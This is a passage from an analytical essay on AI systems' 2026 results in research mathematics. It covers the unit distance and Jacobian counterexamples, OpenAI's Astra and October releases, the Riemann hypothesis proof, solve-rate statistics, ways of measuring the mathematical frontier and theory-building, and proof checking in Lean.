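Larger systems could lose this advantage, because they may also need far more points or have factors that don't combine properly. A theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in the 1960s provides sequences of systems in which both costs stay under control. If f measures the size of the system, there are at most Bᶠ points and at least Aᶠ unit distances, where A and B are fixed and A is larger. Therefore

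number of pairs ≥ n^(log A / log B)

and the exponent stays above 1 however large the system gets. If A were 1,100 and B were 1,000, for example, it would be about 1.014. The exponent that Alon and colleagues work out is only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. For that gain to double the number of pairs, n would have to be a number with roughly 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Nobody could draw such an arrangement, but the conjecture is about what happens as n grows without limit, so any fixed gain refutes it.

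Sawin explains why an expert could have come close and given up. The obvious generalisation is to pick one larger number system and, as Erdős did, let the primes grow. This gives exactly Erdős's count in every system, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters. The count improves only when the primes stay fixed and the system grows.

The model produced the proof in a single attempt, given only the problem. People at OpenAI then improved the presentation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and the nine mathematicians shortened the argument. Alon and colleagues give no figure for the computing cost. Arul Shankar, who read the model's chain of thought (the working it writes out before answering), reports that the model spent most of its effort trying to disprove the conjecture and tried a great many ideas before finding the right one.

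### How big a hint an expert would have needed

Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. If the shortest useful set of hints takes k bits of information, and an expert who has them needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t

because an expert without hints could try all 2ᵏ possible sets. For the unit distance problem, the first hint is to look for a counterexample. Another is to generalise Erdős's construction, and a third, suggested by Sawin, is to use ever larger number systems with primes of limited size. Gowers guesses that the full set is fairly short, and much shorter than the one needed for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about the related problem of distinct distances.

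By this formula, a machine that tries possibilities a thousand times faster than a person needs about ten fewer bits of hints, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That is enough to beat people on many problems that need short hints, but a proof that needs 50 more bits would still be out of reach with speed alone.

Another AI system later repeated the discovery, which fits the view that the hints were short. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a harness that ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it had produced a 22-page draft with the same central construction as OpenAI's solution. However, the harness's developers chose the problem after OpenAI had solved it, so the run doesn't show how often their system would succeed on open problems.

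### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map moves each point of a space to a new point by formulas that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume around each point. The Jacobian conjecture held that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the first, so no two points land in the same place. Mathematicians usually date the conjecture to 1939, although *Parametrized Jacobian Problem over ℂⁿ and its Complete Resolution* (2026) traces it to an 1884 paper by Ludwig Kraus.

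On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced this map of three-dimensional space, found with Claude Fable 5:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) notes that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every dimension above three, but the two-dimensional case is still open.

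It is much less clear how much of the discovery was Alpöge's. Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, could not tell how Alpöge had found the map, other than by using Claude. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) shows how someone could have found one with very elementary mathematics. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) credits David Speyer with explaining geometrically, within four days, why the map behaves as it does. It extends his explanation, which is based on the tangent lines of a plane curve, to produce further counterexamples.

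The ease of these explanations suggests that the conjecture stood for so long partly because people were trying to prove it rather than disprove it, as with the unit distance conjecture. The discovery itself may still have been hard.

### Ten problems in August

On 1 August OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra, its next major model, had produced results on ten problems. Two of the results attracted the most attention.

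Astra solved two open problems, one about Ramsey numbers and one about groups. Suppose every two points in a set are joined by a line in one of k colours. The Ramsey number for k colours is the smallest number of points for which some three must be joined by lines of a single colour. It is 6 for two colours and 17 for three, and Astra proved that it grows faster than any exponential function of k. A group is a system of symmetries, and it is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. Astra constructed the first known group that is not sofic.

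OpenAI said finding the ten solutions cost about $2,000 in total for model use at its public prices. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, according to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The $2,000 apparently excludes the problems Astra failed to solve. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI says OpenAI also tried the Millennium problems without success, and guesses that the model solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it attempted.

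### Navier–Stokes, the October release and the Riemann hypothesis

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The prize problem asks whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite. In September OpenAI's agents proved that the speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the prize rules allow. Live Science reported that the run took 88 hours and cost millions of dollars. Mathematicians still dispute who deserves credit for the method. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who also used AI heavily, posted a proof for a fluid with no outside force.

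The October release was much broader. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 of them. Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer estimate in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that an average result used very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing.

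One result from the release concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved in November. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, and the hypothesis is that all its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on the vertical line at 1/2. In October, OpenAI's model proved that none lies to the right of 7/8. OpenAI said that this result did not come from its standard procedure, so Leech and colleagues assume that it cost far more than average.

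The positions of the zeros limit how much the number of primes below x can differ from a standard estimate. The October result limits the error to about x^(7/8), while the full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about x^(1/2). When x is 10¹⁶, these limits are roughly 10¹⁴ and 10⁸, so the limit from the full hypothesis is about a million times smaller.

Alpöge released the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November as a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, according to Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026). He and Claude produced the proof together. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

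### Grading autonomy and significance

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes grading autonomy separately from scientific significance, because a famous result can depend heavily on a human partner and a fully automatic one can be trivial. Its autonomy scale has six levels. At level 0, AI does only the calculations and searches that a person requests. At level 2, it combines several scientific tasks. At level 3, it chooses experiments, analyses the results and revises its approach to a question that people have set. At level 4, people set only a broad domain, and the system forms its own questions within it.

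The scale was designed for laboratories, but it fits mathematics if an attempted proof counts as an experiment. The placements below are approximate.

| Result | Autonomy | What people did | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | 3 | Chose the problem, improved the write-up | Gowers would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation |
| Jacobian | 2 or 3 | Unclear | On Stephen Smale's list of problems for the 21st century |
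| August's ten | 3 | Chose the problems, wrote the papers with the model | Includes one of the most important problems in group theory, by Gowers's account |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | 3 | Chose the problem, organised the agents | Millennium problem |
| October's 372 | Mostly 3 | Chose about 4,000 problems | Very mixed, with at least three of Fields Medal level, in the view of Leech and colleagues |
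| Riemann hypothesis | 2 | Guided the approach | Millennium problem |

None of the results reaches level 4, because people chose every question. The Riemann hypothesis result, the most famous of the year, ranks below several lesser ones for autonomy. Alpöge did some of the work, so the result isn't proof that AI alone is superhuman at mathematics. The October results are individually less famous but better evidence of what a model can do by itself.

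### The October solve rate

Wood warned in May that a single success does not show how often AI had wrongly claimed a proof. The October release is more informative because OpenAI disclosed that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI reported results on 372 of them, or about 9.3%.

That figure includes partial solutions. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions (5.9% of the original list) and about 100 solutions in special cases (2.5%). The withdrawal of three manuscripts the next day hardly changes these rates.

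If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, trying all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million. That is between $1,700 and $17,000 per full solution, including the failures, which is still less than a few months of a mathematician's salary.

A rate of 5.9% means little unless we know how hard the problems were, because solve rates depend at least as much on who chose the problems as on the system that tried them. AI systems had solved three of the 50 problems on Epoch AI's list of open problems when the Understanding AI comment appeared. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the Erdős problems that Adamczewski and Bloom tested. Leech and colleagues mention a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement.

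There is also no human success rate for comparison. People had solved none of the 4,000 problems, if all were really open, but nobody knows how many they would have solved with the same budget. A team of specialists who spent a few weeks on each problem would surely solve some, but they would need decades to get through the list. The model's ability to try every problem is a large part of its advantage. Daniel Litt observed in May that the best autonomous results had come from running AI through whole lists of problems, whereas a mathematician picks a few questions and tries to understand them deeply.

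### Gowers's argument from the missing flood

In an August essay on large language models (LLMs), *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026), Gowers argued that AI had not overtaken humans across the whole of mathematics. Gowers reasoned that models work much faster than people, so if they were also better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics, there would be a flood of results. There was no such flood in early August.

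The logic is valid, and the first premise is hard to dispute. The second is weaker than it looks, because a flood also requires somebody to run the model on many problems and publish the results. If Astra's ten solutions really cost only $2,000, money was not the obstacle, but OpenAI may not have tried many more problems yet. The absence of a flood was also hard to confirm. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined how quickly problems on established lists were being solved and concluded that AI had probably accelerated mathematics, but that the effect was difficult to benchmark.

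The October release contained about 234 full solutions, more than twice the 111 changes of status on Bloom's list in the 20 months to August 2025. The comparison is rough because the two lists contain different problems. Even so, Gowers's third premise was no longer tenable after October.

This does not reverse the conclusion. Gowers argued that an AI superior at everything would produce a flood of results, but he did not claim that nothing else could. A model that is much better than people at one activity, and cheap enough to use thousands of times, can also produce one. All 372 results answered questions people had already posed, so they are no evidence about whether AI can invent good questions or build theories. The October model was also newer than the one Gowers was writing about, which may have been as limited in August as he thought.

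Gowers expected the argument to become outdated quickly and described the essay as mainly a record of early August. The essay has held up better as an account of which problems models solve.

### Whether AI is mainly good at counterexamples

The counterexamples Gowers had in mind in August were those to the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, and arguably the Ramsey and non-sofic results. When he first heard about the unit distance result in May, he mistook it for a proof and spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

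The August essay is more careful, partly because it is surprisingly hard to define a counterexample. The logical form of a statement doesn't settle whether proving it counts as finding one. For example, in 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, this says that some number N exists beyond which the rule always holds, so N could be called a counterexample to the claim that no such number exists. Nobody would call it that, because all the difficulty lies in proving something about every odd number beyond N.

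Gowers calls something a counterexample only if it refutes a statement that people had good reason to believe. Few experts strongly believed that all groups were sofic, so he prefers to call Astra's group an example, although OpenAI's paper calls it a counterexample. He had once worked on the Ramsey problem in what turned out to be the right direction, so he saw the answer as a mild confirmation, though it was a counterexample for those who had expected exponential growth.

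Gowers credits models with wide knowledge and patience, which suit some ways of finding examples better than others. They help with checking standard examples, picking an object at random, or building one step by step to satisfy a list of easy conditions. Other methods require a sense of whether an approach is getting anywhere. Gowers calls this sense a "nose" and suspects that people still have a better one than models. These methods include starting with an almost unspecified object and adding details as the proof requires them, or making a guess, working out what is wrong with it and guessing again.

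The evidence for that suspicion is mostly anecdotal. When Gowers discussed open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, it often failed to answer a question but claimed to have reduced it to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but after it had happened five times there was no obvious progress. Gowers suggests that training might not fix the problem because published proofs leave out the dead ends their authors went down. However, a model that can explore thousands of dead ends has less need to sense which approaches are promising.

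Some AI proofs were already hard to explain as lucky searches. In the spring, an amateur, Liam Price, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of a 60-year-old Erdős problem about sets of whole numbers. The model found a proof of less than a page, using an approach people had not tried. Jared Lichtman of Stanford University called it a proof from "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of perfect proofs (*AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics*, Physics World, 2026).

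The October release provided the first large sample. Leech and colleagues classify 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, as counterexamples. In *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), the Chinese outlet 机器之心 found only about 50 through a rough keyword search of the summaries. Gowers's difficulty with definitions may explain part of the gap, but most of the results were proofs on either count.

This share alone can't show whether the model is better at counterexamples, because nobody knows how many of the 4,000 problems could be solved with one. If 10% could, the model solved 78 of those 400, or about 20%, compared with 8% of the rest, which would be a strong bias towards counterexamples. If 20% could, it solved about 10% of them and 9% of the rest, which would be almost no bias.

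djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, looked at the 300 most-discussed open problems and found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's over the past decade. On those figures, AI's solutions are, if anything, slightly less likely than mathematicians' to be counterexamples. The two sets of problems differed, since AI could solve only what people had left open, but a strong preference for counterexamples should still have been visible.

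These figures are compatible with what Gowers observed in August, when the sample was a handful of famous results. They count against the broader idea that AI mainly finds counterexamples, as does Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a statement about every zero of the zeta function. They don't test the claim about a nose. Experts often told Gowers that a solution had amazed them at first but that its approach turned out not to be very novel, and this can be as true of a proof as of a counterexample. In *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, Schneier (2026) similarly sorts AI's advances into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The unit distance disproof belongs in both categories.

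Gowers uses the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem as his benchmark for a surprising proof. The problem is to find the largest number of points one can choose in a certain kind of grid without any three lying in a line. The proof used a method unlike anything Gowers had considered and gave a far better bound than any before it, and other mathematicians rushed to use the method. If an AI system produced something similar, someone would still have to check whether the idea was already in a paper the model had access to.

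## Where the frontier of mathematics lies

Anyone who says that AI is superhuman at mathematics as a whole needs to know how far humans have got. In chess, a single rating list ranks every player, and the top player marks the human frontier, the limit of what the best people have so far done. Mathematicians have no such list. A leading number theorist and a leading topologist may be unable to follow each other's papers, and they rarely attempt the same problem, so no result shows who is ahead.

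Measuring the share of all questions that people have answered doesn't work either, because there are infinitely many questions. Tao (2026) points out that anyone can generate open problems, for example by asking for an extremely distant digit of pi, but the vast majority would teach mathematicians nothing. He compares fruitful problems to drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean, and warns that they may become scarce as people and machines work through them.

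Every attempt to draw the frontier therefore starts by selecting problems and deciding how much each one matters. In general,

share solved = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢ is 1 for a solved problem and 0 for an open one, and wᵢ is the problem's importance. A list of 100 problems gives each entry a weight of 1 and every other question a weight of 0. The weights can matter more than the solutions. Suppose that one of ten problems has a weight of 50 and the other nine have a weight of 5 each. Someone who solves only the big one has solved 10% of the problems by number and 53% by importance. Mathematicians have never agreed on a set of weights, so the people who have tried to measure AI's progress have each had to find a substitute.

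### Counting mentions in papers

In December 2026 djbinder ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, compared with at most 31 in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. No single year before 2026 had more than four solutions. The rate over those six months was at least 70 times the 1992–2025 average.

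The comparison is with the entire profession over a third of a century, a far more demanding standard than a few teams in an afternoon. The people who mentioned the problems also had no reason to favour either side in an argument about AI. But people with heavy AI assistance found some of the recent solutions, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The count therefore compares mathematics done with AI to mathematics done without it, rather than AI alone to mathematicians.

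Counting mentions can also bias the result. Researchers publish far more papers now than in the 1990s, so a problem that stayed open until 2026 has had more chances to be mentioned than one solved in 1995. A famous solution also prompts many papers, so a problem would rise in the ranking because AI had solved it, unless the count stopped before the solution appeared. These effects are unlikely to explain the whole jump. Even if half of the 32 problems were in the ranking only because of them, the other 16 solutions in six months would still be four times the previous record for a full year.

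The method favours large fields, which produce more papers, and misses problems that have no settled name or are too new to have a literature. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) surveyed papers that made substantial use of AI and found 717 records of named open problems in them; 36 of those problems dated from 2026. Some of these may turn out to be important, but hardly anyone has had time to mention them.

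### Asking language models what matters

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 open problems in mathematics* (2026) uses language models to rank problems by importance. The models compare two problems at a time and choose the more important one, based on factors such as the significance of a solution, its reach across fields and the problem's fame. A statistical model then combines these choices into a ranking, much as a chess rating system ranks players from the results of their games. Answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models get full weight, while those from two Chinese model families, GLM and DeepSeek, get weights of 0.95 and 0.90. The October edition draws on a pool of 1,273 problems.

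ProofAtlas estimated the uncertainty in its ranks by recalculating the ranking 1,000 times from resampled comparisons. This measures how much the order depends on which pairs the models happened to compare. It doesn't test whether mathematicians would agree with the order, and ProofAtlas warns that its list is not an expert consensus. Models learn what is important largely from what people have written, so the ranking is probably biased somewhat toward famous problems, as the literature is.

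Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI's October release covered 90 of the top 500, or 18%. If 63% of those were full solutions, as in the whole release, then about 57 problems, or 11% of the list, were fully solved. ProofAtlas's edition dated 6 October, the day of the release, classes 492 of its 500 entries as open, so the 90 presumably come from an earlier edition. When solved problems on a list like this are replaced with open ones, the share solved falls back towards zero, however many have been solved in total.

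ProofAtlas admits only specific questions with exact statements, so a broad research programme can appear only through its individual conjectures. Of the 500 entries, 117 are in number theory and arithmetic geometry, and 34 are in combinatorics and discrete geometry. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, however, combinatorics accounts for by far the most open problems that people have worked on with AI. An impressive tally of AI successes in one field could therefore be weak evidence of progress on what the ranking treats as the centre of the subject.

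### Why 9%, 18% and 32% are not a trend

The October solve rate is 9%, the ProofAtlas share is 18%, and the figure for the most-discussed problems is 32%. Although these figures rise with the importance of the problems, they cannot show that AI does better on more important ones, because almost everything else about them differs too.

| | 9% | 18% | 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 372 of about 4,000 | 90 of 500 | 32 of 100 |
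| How the problems were selected | By OpenAI | By language models | By mentions in papers |
| Period | One release, October 2026 | The same release | Six months to early December 2026 |
| Solvers | One unreleased model | The same model | AI systems and people working with them |
| Successes counted | Full and partial solutions | Problems covered by the release | Resolved problems |

The 18% may understate the success rate of OpenAI's model on the 500 problems, since the 4,000 problems it tried may not have included all of them. If it tried only 300 of the 500, for example, it succeeded on 30% of those it tried. If it tried all 500, it succeeded on 18% of them and on 282 of the other 3,500, or 8%, which would be evidence that it did better on important problems. That would be surprising, unless famous problems offer more special cases to solve.

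The 32% covers more time and more solvers. It includes November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and also the Jacobian conjecture if that ranks high enough. Neither result came from the October release. Comparing the three lists properly would require the same dates, definition of a solution and solvers for each.

Longer lists can make the same achievements look small. The website Left to Solve invites people to point AI agents at 57,410 open problems. Even if all 372 October results were on that list, they would make up only 0.6% of it. Many problems on such lists have never had much attention. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests AI on conjectures from an online encyclopedia of whole-number sequences, says this is probably true of most of them. It includes only conjectures that could be stated with the definitions in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, or with a few short additions.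 An expert quoted by Scientific American says most Erdős problems are individual puzzles whose solutions need not have wider implications.

A more direct way to locate the frontier is to ask how hard mathematicians have tried to solve each problem. For the 50 open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, contributors estimate how many mathematicians have made a serious attempt, with answers from 2–4 up to 50–100. They also guess how long the person best suited to the problem would need for a 50% chance of solving it. These estimates, which none of the larger lists include, are opinions, but they separate problems that experts have tried and failed to solve from those they have ignored.

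The share of problems solved on a public list probably overstates how much of the unlisted mathematics AI could do, because AI users will try listed problems first. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) calls an open problem list "a bullseye painted on your field", because anyone can now paste an entry into a chatbot and wait an hour or two.

### Breadth against depth

Counting solutions strongly favours a system that attempts many problems over a mathematician who spends years on one. Litt had identified this breadth in May as the source of AI's best autonomous results. For example, a system that solves 6% of 4,000 problems produces 240 solutions, while a mathematician who spends three years on one problem with an even chance of success produces half a solution on average. The system's count is 480 times as high, although the mathematician's chance of solving their chosen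 problem was about eight times the system's success rate per problem.

To test depth, researchers have to choose the problems before anyone knows whether AI can solve them. Adamczewski and Bloom did this with 68 Erdős problems, which Bloom chose from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two on a budget of $300 a problem. After further attempts, some more expensive, 63 of the 68 were still open. For two of the solved problems, only one of three attempts succeeded. More money and more attempts helped, but even the best of the five systems tested failed on most of the problems.

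Two of the year's most famous results do seem to reflect depth, meaning sustained work on a single problem. OpenAI's effort on the Navier–Stokes problem used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, equivalent to about 440 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis also came from concentrating on one question. As Pagel notes, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems by the start of 2026, and two more were solved within the year with AI's help.

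Given these results, Litt's observation no longer describes where AI's biggest successes come from. But the results don't show how reliably AI succeeds when a developer commits to one hard problem. Tao complained in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, that "successes are announced and failures are not". OpenAI disclosed the approximate number of problems behind its October results, but nobody has published a full list of the large, concentrated efforts that failed.

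Anderson describes the usual process of working on a problem for years as grinding away at examples, guessing at lemmas, finding out why they are wrong and "carving out the right definitions". By the end, the mathematician may have replaced the original question with a better one. A large number of AI agents may not need to work this way, and the number of hours they can spend on a problem does not show whether they could.

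### Work that no list contains

*First Proof* divides mathematical research into choosing questions, developing theories to approach them, and finding and proving the answers. A list of open problems tests only the last. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving the conjectures.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher offered a way to make the distinction more precise. He described the state of mathematics at a given time as a combination of five things:

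(L, M, Q, R, S)

Kitcher's scheme describes mathematics in five parts: the language mathematicians use, including its concepts (L); their views about how mathematics should be done (M); the questions they consider important (Q); the kinds of reasoning they accept (R); and the statements they accept as true (S). Solving a listed problem adds a statement to S. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) uses the scheme to describe what it calls "making sense", which changes L, Q and M.

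Its example is the move from classical algebraic geometry to the theory of schemes, which Alexander Grothendieck and others developed around 1960. Classical algebraic geometers studied curves and surfaces defined by equations. Schemes are more general and also include the whole numbers, so mathematicians could apply geometric ideas to questions about primes. A list written in 1950 could have included problems that schemes later helped to solve, but not "invent schemes", because nobody yet had the concept.

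William Thurston gave the best-known argument that this kind of work is the point of mathematics. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he warned against starting from the question of how mathematicians prove theorems, because the question assumes that progress consists of proving them. Arora's definition of a superhuman AI mathematician rests on the same assumption. Thurston preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and he defined mathematicians as the humans who do so.

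Thurston had seen the difference early in his own career, when he proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he was much better at proving the theorems than at communicating the ideas behind them, and other mathematicians left the field. The field had gained theorems quickly, but fewer people understood it and worked on it.

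Thurston was not neutral. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was answering a paper in which Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn suggested that Thurston was describing the level of understanding a teacher might want to give students, and added that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about extrapolating from his own experience. Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor, in *As Thurston Says*, find that equally distinguished mathematicians give conflicting accounts of what proofs are for. Thurston's essay is therefore good evidence that a serious standard other than counting theorems existed long before modern AI, but not that the profession had adopted it.

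The lists also omit explaining results. Litt imagined a library with a proof of every theorem and excellent guides to explain them. A mathematician there would immediately start asking questions and keep working until they understood the answers. In the lecture reported in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Tao warned that proofs, now scarce, could start arriving faster than people can absorb them. By Thurston's standard, an unread proof has so far contributed very little. A machine could still do well by that standard if it explained mathematics better than people do.

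### Problems as a proxy

Bessis develops Thurston's view from personal experience. He considers one theorem in an old preprint among his best results, yet he found it shockingly easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. He later used one of those definitions to settle a classical conjecture, which made his reputation. He thinks the earlier work was better mathematics, but the profession rewarded him for settling the conjecture.

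Bessis argues that this reward system used to work because people usually had to invent new concepts to solve a major problem, so a solution was good evidence of a conceptual advance. He estimates that a typical mathematician has read a few hundred of the millions of existing papers, less than 0.1%, while an AI model can train on nearly all of them. The model can therefore find problems that can be solved by connecting two existing ideas, without a new concept. Bessis calls the value of all such unmade connections the Overhang and expects it to be gigantic.

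While writing up the most original idea of his career, Bessis discovered that it was essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant branch of mathematics. A model might have noticed the similarity first and reached the conjecture before him. If many of AI's solutions come from noticing such similarities, they show that AI is superhuman at using what people have built, but leave open whether it can build something comparable.

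The October release gives mixed evidence. Leech and colleagues describe the result that no zero of the zeta function lies to the right of 7/8 as mainly a way of making two existing methods compatible, which fits the Overhang well, but four other papers in the release cite it. Another paper settles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem by showing that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof depends on two other new results from the release. The model's work was therefore cumulative to some extent, but citing one's own theorems is much less than inventing a new language for a subject.

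The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg observed in the 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong* that many calculations that once counted as research now seem no more creative than adding long numbers. If machines take over more of today's research, Ellenberg wrote, mathematicians will reclassify it as "computation". In 2026, Understanding AI reported a similar view from Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal. Deng expected people to keep supplying new theories while AI handled technical details, and to keep redefining what counts as a technical detail.

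Taken as a definition, this makes it impossible for AI ever to be superhuman at mathematics. If mathematics at any given time is whatever mathematicians do that machines can't, then nothing a machine can do counts as mathematics, even proving every open conjecture and designing the next ten theories. The rule may be a sensible guide for mathematicians deciding what to work on next, but it can't be used to judge an AI system. Jacob Tsimerman expects AI to become capable of theory-building, as it did with contest problems and research problems, which people also once thought were out of its reach.

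Bessis admits that an appeal to understanding can sound like "an all-too-convenient excuse". He replies that problems were only ever a proxy for understanding, and that mathematicians said so before AI was any good at solving them. He had quoted Thurston to this effect in a book written five years earlier. This answers the charge that the standard changes as AI improves, because Thurston's test does not depend on what machines can do. It explains less well why outsiders should have known. By Bessis's own account, mathematicians gave the best jobs to people who proved the hardest theorems, while "definitions are worth zero points". Developers who measured mathematical ability by theorems were therefore using the same measure as the profession.

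Earlier in 2026, Bessis imagined an AI laboratory producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year and worried that mathematicians who then talked about understanding would look like sore losers. He did not expect that exact scenario, but the proof that arrived in November was 17 million lines long.

### What a test of theory-building could look like

Bessis proposes a Mathematical Intelligence Scale, similar to the levels used for self-driving cars, on which a perfect score in First Proof might earn level 3 out of 10. Experts would have to judge the upper levels subjectively, which he thinks they should accept because choosing the problems for any test is already subjective. A scale would discourage people from treating a perfect score on one test as mastery of mathematics, but experts would still need something to observe before assigning a level.

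Researchers have made a small start. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) asks an AI system to come up with two definitions of the Euler characteristic and find a meaningful relation between them, starting from data and elementary knowledge. For a solid with flat faces, the Euler characteristic is

V − E + F

the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and so does any other solid without holes. Mathematicians also have a definition based on counting holes of different dimensions, which gives the same number. Seeing that the two must agree is a genuine piece of theory. But the Euler characteristic is in countless textbooks, so a language model could be remembering it. Training a model only on mathematics written before a concept appeared would reduce this problem, though for older concepts there might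 be too little text to train a capable model.

For new theories, one option is to measure how much easier they make other work. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, picture formal mathematics as a vast network of statements and the proofs that connect them, of which people can understand only small ribbons. In such a network, a good definition works as a shortcut. A simple score for a theory would be

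saving = Σ (Lᵢ − Lᵢ′) − D

where Lᵢ is the length of the best existing proof of theorem i, Lᵢ′ is its length using the theory, and D is the length of the theory itself. A 40-page theory that cuts five pages from each of 20 proofs saves 60 pages. Someone other than the developer would have to choose the theorems in advance, or the developer could pick only those that the theory happens to help.

This score would be unfair to ambitious theories in their early years. Grothendieck's founding treatise on schemes runs to well over a thousand pages, and when it began to appear there were few proofs it could shorten. A blind trial could supplement the score. Organisers would mix definitions and questions proposed by AI with others from mathematicians' unpublished work, and ask experts which ones they would use. Several years later, the organisers could check which ones other researchers had taken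 up.

Applying Thurston's standard to an AI system requires a test on people. Researchers could randomly assign graduate students to learn a subject from either the system's new framework or the best existing account, then give both groups the same unfamiliar problems. If the students who learned from the system's framework did consistently better across many subjects, the system would have advanced human understanding, which a list of solved problems cannot show.

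Finding a human baseline would be harder. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist whom Bessis quotes, had an idea for objects called diamonds long before he could define them. He took several months or perhaps a year to find the name, and another two or three to write down the correct definition. If a comparison gave people that much time, the AI system's developer would probably have replaced the system several times before the results were reported.

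## Checking proofs by computer and by reading

A count of solved problems is reliable only if the proofs are correct, and by late 2026 AI systems were producing proofs that few mathematicians, if any, could have found. Experts can still judge such work because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. If there are ten possible moves at each step of a proof, there are 10⁵⁰ ways to make 50 moves, but a reader of the finished proof has only 50 steps to check.

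Checking a proof is harder in practice, because mathematicians leave out steps they expect readers to fill in. In 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A reviewer found a serious flaw, and Wiles needed about a year to fix it.

Readers also judge a proof partly by how it is written. Tao explains in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, so a bad proof usually looked bad. AI systems write fluently whether or not the argument is right. Tao thinks making them write proofs in a language a computer can check would, in principle, solve most of this problem.

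### How Lean checks a proof

Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes Lean as the most popular such language among mathematicians. Its main attraction for Taylor is Mathlib, because a proof can use any result already in the library. Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, (Nat.two_mul n).symm⟩
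```

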